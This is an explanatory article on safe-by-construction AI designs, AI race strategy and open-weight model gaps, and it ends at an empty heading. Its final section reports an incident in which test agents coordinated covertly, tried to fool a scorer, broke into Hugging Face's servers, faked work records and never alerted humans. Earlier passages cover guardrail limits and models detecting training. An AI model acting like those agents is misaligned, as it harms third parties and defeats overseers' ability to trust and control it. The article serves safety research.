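# Safe-by-construction AI and the AI race: winning it, slowing hostile developers, or holding back together

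## What is AI that is safe by construction, and why might building it not be enough?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is safe by construction when its designers intend its safety to follow from how they build it, and not only from testing and correction afterwards. Some researchers call the same idea "safe by design". Engineers in other fields have long worked this way. For example, if a lift has brakes that grip the rails when the cable goes slack, its safety does not depend on an inspector having spotted a worn cable. In AI the idea is newer and has mostly not been put into practice. Its supporters are mainly concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because more capable systems can do more damage when they fail.

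Even if the research succeeds, a company that builds such a system makes only its own product safe. Another developer can continue with a dangerous design, out of haste or on purpose. How the builders of safe AI should respond is more a question of strategy than of computer science, and people who agree about the technology give very different answers.

### Testing and correcting, or designing

Developers train a frontier model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of human text, then use reinforcement learning to reward the responses people prefer. They test the result, train against the faults they find, and put filters and monitoring around the released product, hoping that one layer will catch what another misses.

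This practice has improved but is still unreliable. Tests described in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) showed sophisticated attackers getting past the safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be after release, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. This matters because developers can correct only the faults that tests reveal.

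Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs that report, called the current method a game of cat and mouse in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, and said the mouse is growing. He objects that nobody can offer strong assurance that the method will work, though he did not claim to know that it will fail, and he regards even a 1% chance of disaster as unacceptable. Others in the field have become less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that one safety researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, left his job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, and that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article's own view is that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

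The alternative is to choose a kind of system that we have reason to expect will behave safely, even before testing it. Stuart Russell, another prominent computer scientist, contrasted requiring companies to build safe systems with letting them build systems first and then try, and fail, to make them safe (World Economic Forum, 2023). Two proposals for such systems recur. Scientist AI, from Bengio's research organisation LawZero, is a model that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines guaranteed safe AI as a system that comes with a quantitative guarantee that it meets a stated safety specification.

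### Safe against what?

"Safe" here usually means safe from misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. For example, a chatbot that has learned to please users may endorse a vulnerable user's dangerous plan, although nobody at the company wanted that. Misuse is when people use an AI system to do harm on purpose, such as a criminal using a ready-made AI attack tool. Underground markets now sell such tools, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from misuse by who is responsible. In misuse, the system may work exactly as its makers designed it.

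*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) limits its safety argument for Scientist AI to misalignment arising inside the model. It leaves out honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and people who deliberately use an honest model to cause harm. Scientist AI is not an agent (an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions, often over many steps). But a user could easily ask it what to do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that repeating this loop turns the harmless model into an unguarded agent, and calls for technical, security and legal measures to prevent it. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could do harm "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

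A system that faithfully serves its user is only as good as the user, which *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls the bad principal problem. The paper also describes a "dangerous valley", where a modest safety improvement may make a system safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Without the improvement, the developer would not have released the system.

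Both kinds of harm are harder to contain because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers produced by training that determine what a model does. Meta did this with its Llama models. Anyone can then alter such an open-weight model, strip out its safeguards and run it where no company is watching, and nobody can recall it.

The other feature is race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to trade safety for speed. Bengio gave 80,000 Hours an example from his conversations inside the leading companies. He said they have the money to try a different method of training AI, but keeping up with one another takes all their attention, so they make small changes to their current method instead. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 specialists, said developers have reason to hurry and to spend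 too little on safety because the profits are private while society bears the harms.

### The strategic objection

*Alignment is not all you need*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, warns that solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, may not be enough. A race to deploy may stop developers from applying the solution properly, and a responsible developer who slows down may hand the advantage to a less careful one. The full argument has four premises.

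1. A safe design binds only the developers who adopt it.
2. Unsafe systems remain possible, and they may be cheaper or faster to build.
3. Someone will build or release one.
4. The harm could be too large, or come too fast, for others to undo it.

If all four are true, even a safe design that works does not by itself make the world safe from dangerous AI.

A safe design constrains only those who adopt it. Bengio's team proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other developers' agents. This could extend the benefit beyond the systems its builders make, but only to operators who install the guardrail.

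A bigger question is the size of the safety tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building safely. It could turn out to be small. Bengio expects his design to reason better than present models, which would give even a company that cares only about profit a reason to adopt it. But Russell told the World Economic Forum that the partial answers researchers had in 2023 did not scale and could not compete with the products on sale. Even a low tax would not guarantee that developers build safely. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) imagines that safe systems take about 10% more effort than dangerous ones, and still finds the prospect alarming because so many developers might not make the extra effort.

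Even if a safety method exists, some developers might release a dangerous system. A reader who replied to the LessWrong post doubted this, arguing that failing to apply a safety method is as deadly as not having one, so a company that had worked to find the method would surely use it. This is a fair point about developers who believe in the danger. But Bengio and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, describe others who might not understand how great the danger is or might judge the gain worth the risk, and a few people who would be glad to see AI replace humanity. The post's author replied that a system can do exactly what its creators want, and work out well for them, while being bad for everyone else.

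The last premise separates AI from more familiar dangers. One car maker's good brakes don't prevent crashes caused by another's bad ones, but people accept that risk because a crash is local and the authorities can investigate, punish and change the rules. Grey and Segerie use "existential" only for harms that end humanity or permanently cut off its prospects, and after such a harm nobody would be in a position to apply the lesson. Speed could also make correction difficult, even when the harm is less extreme. If AI systems come to do the research that produces more capable AI systems (recursive self-improvement), a dangerous developer might pull away before others had organised a response. Someone who expects AI disasters to be limited and slow enough to correct can accept the other three premises without being very worried.

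The argument also doesn't depend on an AI escaping human control. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, holds that even an obedient superintelligent AI could be quite dangerous, because the fundamental danger lies in the power it would confer and in how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to develop. He thinks the many people who dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue machine implausible are making a mistake.

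### Four kinds of dangerous developer

The "someone" in the argument could be any of several very different parties, and a measure that stops one may have no effect on another.

A rival state may carefully keep its own AI under control and still endanger others, because it wants the technology for military advantage. It has money, engineers and intelligence services, and another country's safety laws do not apply to it, though a treaty or a threat might restrain it.

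A hostile actor is a state, company, group or person willing to build or use dangerous AI against others. A careless company intends no harm, but it underrates the risk or believes it cannot delay. Regulation, liability or a safe design that costs little to adopt can change the company's behaviour, but giving the same design to a hostile state would not change that state's intentions.

A criminal who uses published model weights is hardly a developer. He does not train a frontier model and only needs to download a model and have enough computing power to run and modify it. An agreement to limit the training of new models would not affect those already released, and no company can cut off his access because he is not its customer. Harm can be prevented earlier, when a developer decides whether to publish the weights, or later, by protecting whatever he attacks.

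Someone could also steal a model that its developer meant to keep private. Karnofsky notes that the weights are nearly all a thief needs to make a cheap working copy. Keeping out a state's hackers may take far better security than a business would normally buy. Theft complicates any plan that relies on the careful side having the best models, since those are also the models most worth stealing. A thief may also be able to bypass part of a safe design. In Scientist AI, the guardrail is part of the software around the model, so someone with the weights could presumably run the model without it.

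One party can play two of these roles. For example, a state that lags behind in research may have its hackers try to steal the leader's model weights.

### Racing through a minefield

The best-known image of the dilemma comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic. In December 2022, he compared it to several players racing through a minefield. Each hopes to be ahead, but anyone who moves too quickly can set off a mine big enough to endanger them all.

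Karnofsky assumes that AI able to automate scientific research may arrive soon, that such systems may have dangerous aims, and that it may be hard to tell whether they do, partly because training against bad behaviour can teach a system to hide it. He divides the players into the cautious, who take misalignment very seriously, and the incautious. He hopes the cautious together will always be strong enough to "contain" the others, which means stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. To do this, the cautious will probably need powerful AI of their own. If they build none, the incautious will end up with the stronger systems, but if they hurry, they may cause a catastrophe themselves. They have to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower them and slowly enough to notice dangers in their own, and there may be no speed that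 meets both conditions.

Karnofsky also described two companies that would both love to go slowly and race only because they fear each other. That is close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Bengio describes the present competition in the same terms. By July 2025 Karnofsky had come to reject this account of the real race. According to the interviewer Rob Wiblin, he strongly disputes that everyone involved wants to slow down and merely feels forced to continue. This matters because a way to trust one another would be enough only for developers who already want to slow down, and the rest would have to be persuaded or compelled.

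Five answers to the strategic objection are in circulation, and many writers combine several of them.

- Defend: the builders of safe AI use it to protect everyone else, for instance by finding and repairing security holes before attackers exploit them.
- Win: the careful side builds up a lead over its rivals, in months of progress or in computing power, and perhaps a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower or constrain all of them.
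- Slow hostile developers: governments hold dangerous projects back from outside, with measures that range from sanctions to cyberattacks and military force.
- Slow down alone: a leading company or country chooses pacing, which means developing frontier AI below the fastest possible speed, or a pause, which means halting the development of more capable AI, without waiting for its rivals.
- Agree on restraint: rivals accept common limits and rely on verification, ways of checking that the others are keeping to them.

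## How would safe-by-construction designs work, and how far have they got?

No safe-by-construction design has yet produced a frontier system. Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to have no goals, because he sees unwanted goals as the source of the danger. Guaranteed safe AI allows a system to pursue goals but requires a mathematical guarantee about its effects. Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, want computer chips that run only programs with such a guarantee.

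### Scientist AI, a predictor without goals

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. In their July 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues trace such misbehaviour to ordinary training. A model that learns to continue human text may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for how its answers affect the people judging them, which can teach it to steer people rather than inform them. Nobody chose the resulting goals, and they may not show in what the model writes.

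Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build an alternative, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the ways a system can act on the world. A system can have more or less of each, and LawZero's researchers want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. A weather model is a crude example. It may forecast a storm very well, but it cannot cause one and has no goal that depends on whether one comes.

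The design begins with the training data, where software labels each record either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proved theorem, or as a "communication act", meaning that a named source said something at a certain time. For example, the data records that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and the model has to estimate separately the probability that this is true. The labelling is meant to teach the model to explain why people write what they write, instead of writing like them.

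Training then produces the predictor, a neural network that can estimate how likely a statement is to be true. The ideal estimate is the Bayesian posterior, which is calculated by starting with a very broad range of possible explanations of the world, favouring the simpler ones, and reweighting each by how well it accounts for the data. Nobody can compute this exactly on such a scale, so the network approximates it. The predictor can answer immediately, or a companion model called the Explainer can first suggest intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch, and the predictor estimates how likely each is to be true.

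The most important rule in LawZero's design is that training must never reward or penalize a predictor for whether its own forecasts come true. Otherwise, the predictor could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. For example, forecasting that a candidate will lose an election could discourage her supporters from voting. The election result may still enter the data for a later training run as an ordinary fact. LawZero calls the property that results from this rule consequence invariance. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues also suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence.

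A predictor of this kind can describe how a liar would behave without lying itself. If the system needs to do something, such as search the web, ordinary code around the predictor does it. That code, called scaffolding, is supposed to be open to inspection and contains the guardrail.

### The guardrail, and how small risks add up

Once an operator has connected an agent to the guardrail, the guardrail checks each action the agent proposes. It uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm would be if the action went ahead, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

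The 2026 paper uses a more careful rule, which it states for the predictor's own answers. The guardrail compares the odds of harm if it releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it, and blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the odds by too large a factor. This keeps the guardrail from blocking an answer because of a danger that was there anyway. But when the danger is already high, even a smaller factor can mean a large increase in risk. A guardrail that blocked only rises of a hundredfold or more in the odds would stop an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, but allow one that raised it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 3. The operator would have to set the threshold much lower. The rule also assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. Blocking a command that would switch off an overheating pump is not cautious, and Bengio and colleagues say that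 such cases need separate analysis.

Even if a guardrail estimates risk accurately, small risks add up over many actions. Suppose it allows any action with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. If an agent takes a million actions, each exactly at the limit, the expected number of harms is 100. Most real actions would be far below the limit, so this is an upper bound on the expected number. But 10,000 actions at the limit would carry a 63% chance of at least one harm, if the risks are independent. To keep the expected number of harms over a million actions to at most one, the operator would have to lower the limit to 1 in a million.

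Bengio and colleagues therefore set two limits, one on the risk from each release and one on the total risk added over the deployment. They suggest treating the total as a budget that each release partly uses up, but they leave the details to future work. The guardrail can also take past requests into account, which should help when someone has split a harmful plan into harmless-looking steps.

### What the 2026 paper proves

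A guardrail is only as good as the predictor behind it. The worst case is a predictor that underestimates exactly those dangers that would let a harmful plan through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, using it would raise the odds of a chosen harmful event by more than the total limit. The event might be that the system escapes human oversight. Their main theorem puts a bound on the probability that training produces such a predictor:

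probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If we sorted a vast number of untrained, randomly set predictors into groups by their distance from the honest target, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

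The case for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, over 100 critical moments with each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments in the same direction. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 1 in 10^20,000.

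Bengio and colleagues say that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the example depends almost entirely on independence. The same network makes all 10,000 judgements, so if it had wrongly learned that a certain style of flattery is harmless, that one error could affect thousands of conversations. R might still be tiny, but the calculation does not show that it is.

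They argue that C should be small because consequence invariance means nothing in training pushes towards the dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, if a feature it rewards for other reasons happened to correlate with being dangerous.

The theorem follows from its assumptions in a few lines of algebra, so the main question is whether those assumptions hold. In practice, researchers cannot compute C or R directly. They could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small. The argument also needs data and starting assumptions that nobody has rigged, and a guardrail that would keep the total risk within its limit if the predictor were perfectly honest. It measures danger by what the data support. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is toxic, an honest predictor could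 approve its release, and that would not count as a failure under the theorem.

Someone who doubts C can still rely on a simpler result in the paper. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the honest target and becomes as safe as that target would be. This result gives no protection against a dangerous predictor that appears along the way, a risk the main theorem is meant to address.

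The 2026 paper makes a serious argument for a research programme, but it is far from certifying that a product is safe. It lists what the labelling of data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and it leaves experimental tests of its assumptions to future work. In one of LawZero's published experiments on existing language models, researchers disturbed the internal signals of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models processed a passage, then asked them which sentence had been disturbed. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers use one of these disturbances in training, the researchers discuss whether a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. If so, that would be a further reason to doubt safety methods that depend on a model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it.

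### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and others, argues that AI should meet the kind of safety standards engineers already expect of aircraft and medical devices. It notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. It argues that testing alone cannot bring a similar improvement in AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day.

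Their framework has three parts. Suppose, for example, that an electricity company wants an AI system to control its grid.

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. Here it would cover how voltages and power flows respond when the controller opens a switch, and how uncertain those responses are.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. It might require that the chance of the controller causing a blackout in a year stays below a stated figure.
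- The verifier checks whether the controller meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that others can inspect.

The strongest evidence is a proof that the system will meet the specification for every possible input. If the verifier cannot prove this, it may establish an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing power. The company can build the controller by any method, and nobody needs to understand its inner workings, as long as the verifier can establish one of these results.

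AI designs can be ranked by their world models. At the lowest level, the developer has no world model and relies on whatever the training data contain. Higher up are models of cause and effect that AI helps to write and human experts check in full, and above those are models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Dalrymple and his co-authors count Bengio's approach as a safe-by-construction design and place it in the middle, because the AI learns the world model and people can test it against established science.

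### Chips that refuse unproved programs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) worry that criminals can misuse openly published AI, however well its makers aligned it. They propose "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys certain rules, and "provably compliant hardware", which checks the proof and will not run software without a valid one. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking it takes little computation, and even a superintelligent system cannot produce a valid proof of something false.

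Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that wants AI to design and spread a virus. The data centre's chips would not run an AI program without a safety certificate. If the group got past that, the DNA synthesis machine would not make the virus, and the drones would not carry it. They would begin with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the advanced chips that run AI and the factories that make them.

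This is the only design that could constrain an unwilling developer, so people have also considered similar hardware for checking compliance with treaties. But it would require chipmakers, rather than AI developers, to adopt it. Tegmark and Omohundro say the law would have to require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to take part. Chips already sold without the check would presumably still run any program.

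The proposal would also be hard for AI developers to adopt. Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are too messy to verify easily, so they would use them to discover useful methods and then have AI rewrite those methods as code that a computer can check. They acknowledge that this is controversial. Today's frontier models are neural networks, so companies would have to replace the models they sell.

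### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest practical attempt at guaranteed safety described here is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British agency where Dalrymple was a programme director. It started in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs.

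In November 2025 the agency cancelled an £18 million strand of the programme that would have paid a team to develop the necessary machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. The programme then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

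One reason for the changes, according to ARIA's programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, was that progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. In the revised thesis of May 2026, also called *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will instead concentrate on making society more resilient.

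ARIA's programme now builds open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct. One candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send their signals over the internet. HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, is a good precedent. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. If ARIA's programme succeeds, it will make important targets harder to attack, which is a worthwhile result but a more modest one than a frontier AI that comes with a guarantee.

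### Can a model of the world be good enough?

A proof about a world model applies to the real world only as far as the model is right. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible. When physicists next revise their theories, he writes, "the relevance of the proof might go out the window". He also suspects that any design that could be proven safe would need too much computing power to build.

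Dalrymple and his co-authors reply that the world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a system proved safe for n steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step, this comes to about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. The reply is sound, but a guarantee that accounts for model error can shrink quickly when a system runs for a long time.

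They also argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan to take control would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because an attacker needs to be right only about the route it takes, while a guarantee has to cover every route. The AI's model might also be accurate but not readable by people. They accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and readability, especially in modelling human behaviour. They suggest proving the system safe for a whole range of things that people might do, though fewer useful actions will pass as that range widens.

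Their last reply, probably the best of the three, is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. Someone who rejects guaranteed safe AI because its model might be wrong still has to rely on test results, which depend on the same kind of assumption in a form that is harder to check.

### AI can now write the proofs, but who writes the specification?

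Until recently the most practical objection was that proof takes too much work. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of the "gargantuan effort" of verifying a complete operating system, and Ammann notes that the effort has tended to scale poorly with system size. They expected AI to help. In 2020 an OpenAI model could prove 56.5% of the theorems in a standard collection, and in 2022 a Meta system proved 82.6%. In 2026 AI systems produced machine-checked proofs for famous problems that had been open for decades.

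This makes the complaint much less convincing. Nobody has to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a small, well-tested program can check the result. Dalrymple points out that requiring a proof also makes cheating harder, because a proof has to cover every case, whereas an AI that only has to pass a set of tests can write code that works only for those tests. Skill at proving theorems in pure mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to proving things about a neural network that runs a power grid, and Ammann warns that a direct proof about such a network may be out of reach. Her programme is working on certificates, compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check, and that imply the property people care about.

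A proof checker can establish only that a system meets its specification, not that the specification includes everything it should. Mathematicians agree on the precise statement of a famous conjecture, but "never give harmful advice" has no such agreed statement. Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do next, and reasonable people may disagree even when they know all the facts. As AI takes over more of the proving, Ammann writes, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully. Making proofs easier to produce could even make a bad specification more dangerous, because a system that met it would still come with a certificate.

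One partial answer is to begin where specifications are easy to write. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, though this would not stop someone who has stolen them. Another, from Dalrymple and his co-authors, is to use several specifications at once and state them so that a system can satisfy them completely. The system then has no reason to keep seeking a higher score and finding loopholes along the way.

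Bengio and colleagues admit that defining harm well enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They think a less robust definition is enough for their design because they never train the predictor to avoid the harm. The definition matters only for the guardrail and the analysis, and the predictor can account for several readings if the wording is ambiguous. This is an advantage over telling an agent to pursue a goal, but it doesn't protect against harms the designers failed to name.

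### Does the scaffolding bring the agent back?

Most economic demand is for systems that do things, and a predictor can become part of an agent if people keep asking it what to do next.

Bengio and colleagues answer that agents built their way would have their goals in code that people can read and audit, rather than in a network's weights, and that the guardrail would check each action. This is a considerable improvement for an operator who wants to be safe. But the theorem does not extend to such agents or to several interacting predictors, and LawZero is still working on the agentic versions.

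A subtler form of the objection is that a hidden agent might develop inside the predictor. The model's outputs could leave out something it has learned. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to put its reasoning into plain statements, and that training penalises explanations whose stated probabilities are inconsistent. They accept that this is only a partial solution, because some of what a network has learned may never be expressed in sentences.

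### How large is the safety tax?

No one seems to have published a measurement of what any of these designs would cost a frontier developer. The estimates are based on argument, and they disagree.

The optimistic case is that safety would not put a developer at a disadvantage, and might even help. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the predictor useful also makes deception unlikely. The 2025 proposal adds that extra computing power should make a Scientist AI both safer and more accurate, whereas some experiments suggest that present systems become more deceptive as they grow. If the proposal is right, competition for computing power would improve this design's safety as well as its accuracy. Ammann suggests that a system with guarantees could also find customers in fields where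 people now avoid AI because they cannot trust it.

The design has drawbacks besides its effect on accuracy. A guardrail of the kind in the 2026 paper needs at least two estimates for each decision, one with the release and one without it, and more if the Explainer is to reason about them. It will also sometimes block harmless things. The largest drawback may be that consequence invariance rules out training the predictor by rewarding it for results, which is how companies now make their agents more capable. Nobody can say how much ability would be lost until someone builds a predictor with scaffolding and compares it with an ordinary agent on the same work.

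For guaranteed safe AI, the safety tax depends heavily on the task. AI has made proofs much cheaper for software with a clear purpose, and there the tax may soon be small. For a general assistant that talks to millions of people, the developer would first need a specification and a world model that nobody knows how to write. No amount of money would buy the guarantee today, so expressing the tax as a percentage makes little sense.

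### What the designers say about those who will not adopt

None of these researchers claims that a good design is enough. Dalrymple and his co-authors say that technical solutions will not be enough unless people implement them globally, and then turn to the technical side. Tegmark and Omohundro would make implementation compulsory. They compare their rules with the approval of new medicines, where a company must satisfy a government agency before it can sell a drug, but the hardware would enforce their rules.

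Ammann's programme in effect no longer depends on everyone agreeing. It has shifted to resilience, on the assumption that dangerous AI will be available and that other people need better defences against it.

Bengio has made the argument to the public and to the companies' employees. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he urges the researchers he trained, and those who trained on his work, to join the effort for a safer future. He told the news agency AFP that the world needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls (*‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

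## Does a safe model protect anyone from someone else's dangerous one?

A safe model protects people from its own failures, but it protects them from another developer's dangerous model only if somebody uses it as a defence or other developers copy its design. The events of 2026 support most of the strategic objection to safe-by-construction AI. Within months, new abilities reach anyone who can download a model, and one of the leading companies unintentionally let a dangerous system loose. There is much less evidence that the harm from a dangerous model would be too large or too fast for others to undo, because nothing on that scale has happened.

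### Open-weight models are months behind, and nobody can recall them

The best models are closed, so people can use them only through the developer's service. The time the best open-weight models take to match them is roughly how long the world has before a new ability becomes available to everyone without controls.

On 3 December 2026, open-weight models were about three months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first publicly available closed model to match the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. That was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 93 days before 3 December. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's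 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI put the average at four months for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4–6 months on tests with public questions but 8–10 months on private ones. Public questions may have been in a model's training data, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The gap to companies' unreleased models is longer still.

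Hacking ability matters more here than general ability, and the gap between open and closed models is a little wider there. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the two on hacking tasks and simulated company networks. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at 6–7 months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held by December, though both sides had improved. Kimi, the open model, now matched a closed model from June.

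The whole field is moving so quickly that a lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test in July, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, repair a weak safeguard, ban a user or withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently removes these options. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. The published weights retain the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training, and safeguards barely hindered AISI's own tests.

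Open-weight models can also be cheaper. At list prices, one long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. So a careful developer cannot count on cost to keep people away from less controlled models. These prices do not measure the safety tax, however, since many things besides safety affect what a company charges.

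AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results probably overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company. Open release also has benefits, including private use and some kinds of safety research. Whether a release turns out badly depends largely on what defenders do in the months before it.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the AI field. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI gave access to three outside investigators: two from METR, which evaluates frontier models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work, which included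 the models' written reasoning.

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into software through a particular security hole and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other came from those 198.

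Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet. But the agents all installed software from the same internal store, and on 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages there in the names of folders it created. It asked for help, and within hours more than 50 agents were using this message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

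The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI's version did not have. One agent with a large computing budget handed out assignments to the others, and some agents ruined their own chances on a task to gather information for the rest.

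The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. The next day agents used a malicious dataset to read files on the company's servers, then gained the ability to run commands there. About 700 agents joined the attack. By early on 12 July they had spread through much of the infrastructure.

In the records, the agents often identified what they were doing as out of bounds. One wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few held back, including one that declined to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. But none of the agents alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that had considered it. About 7% of the records contained faked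 entries, because agents had found a way to make a record show a different command from the one they ran.

The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. About 5% of the attackers ran on that same model, and nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues warn that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so their account may be too charitable to those agents.

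#### How much harm did it do?

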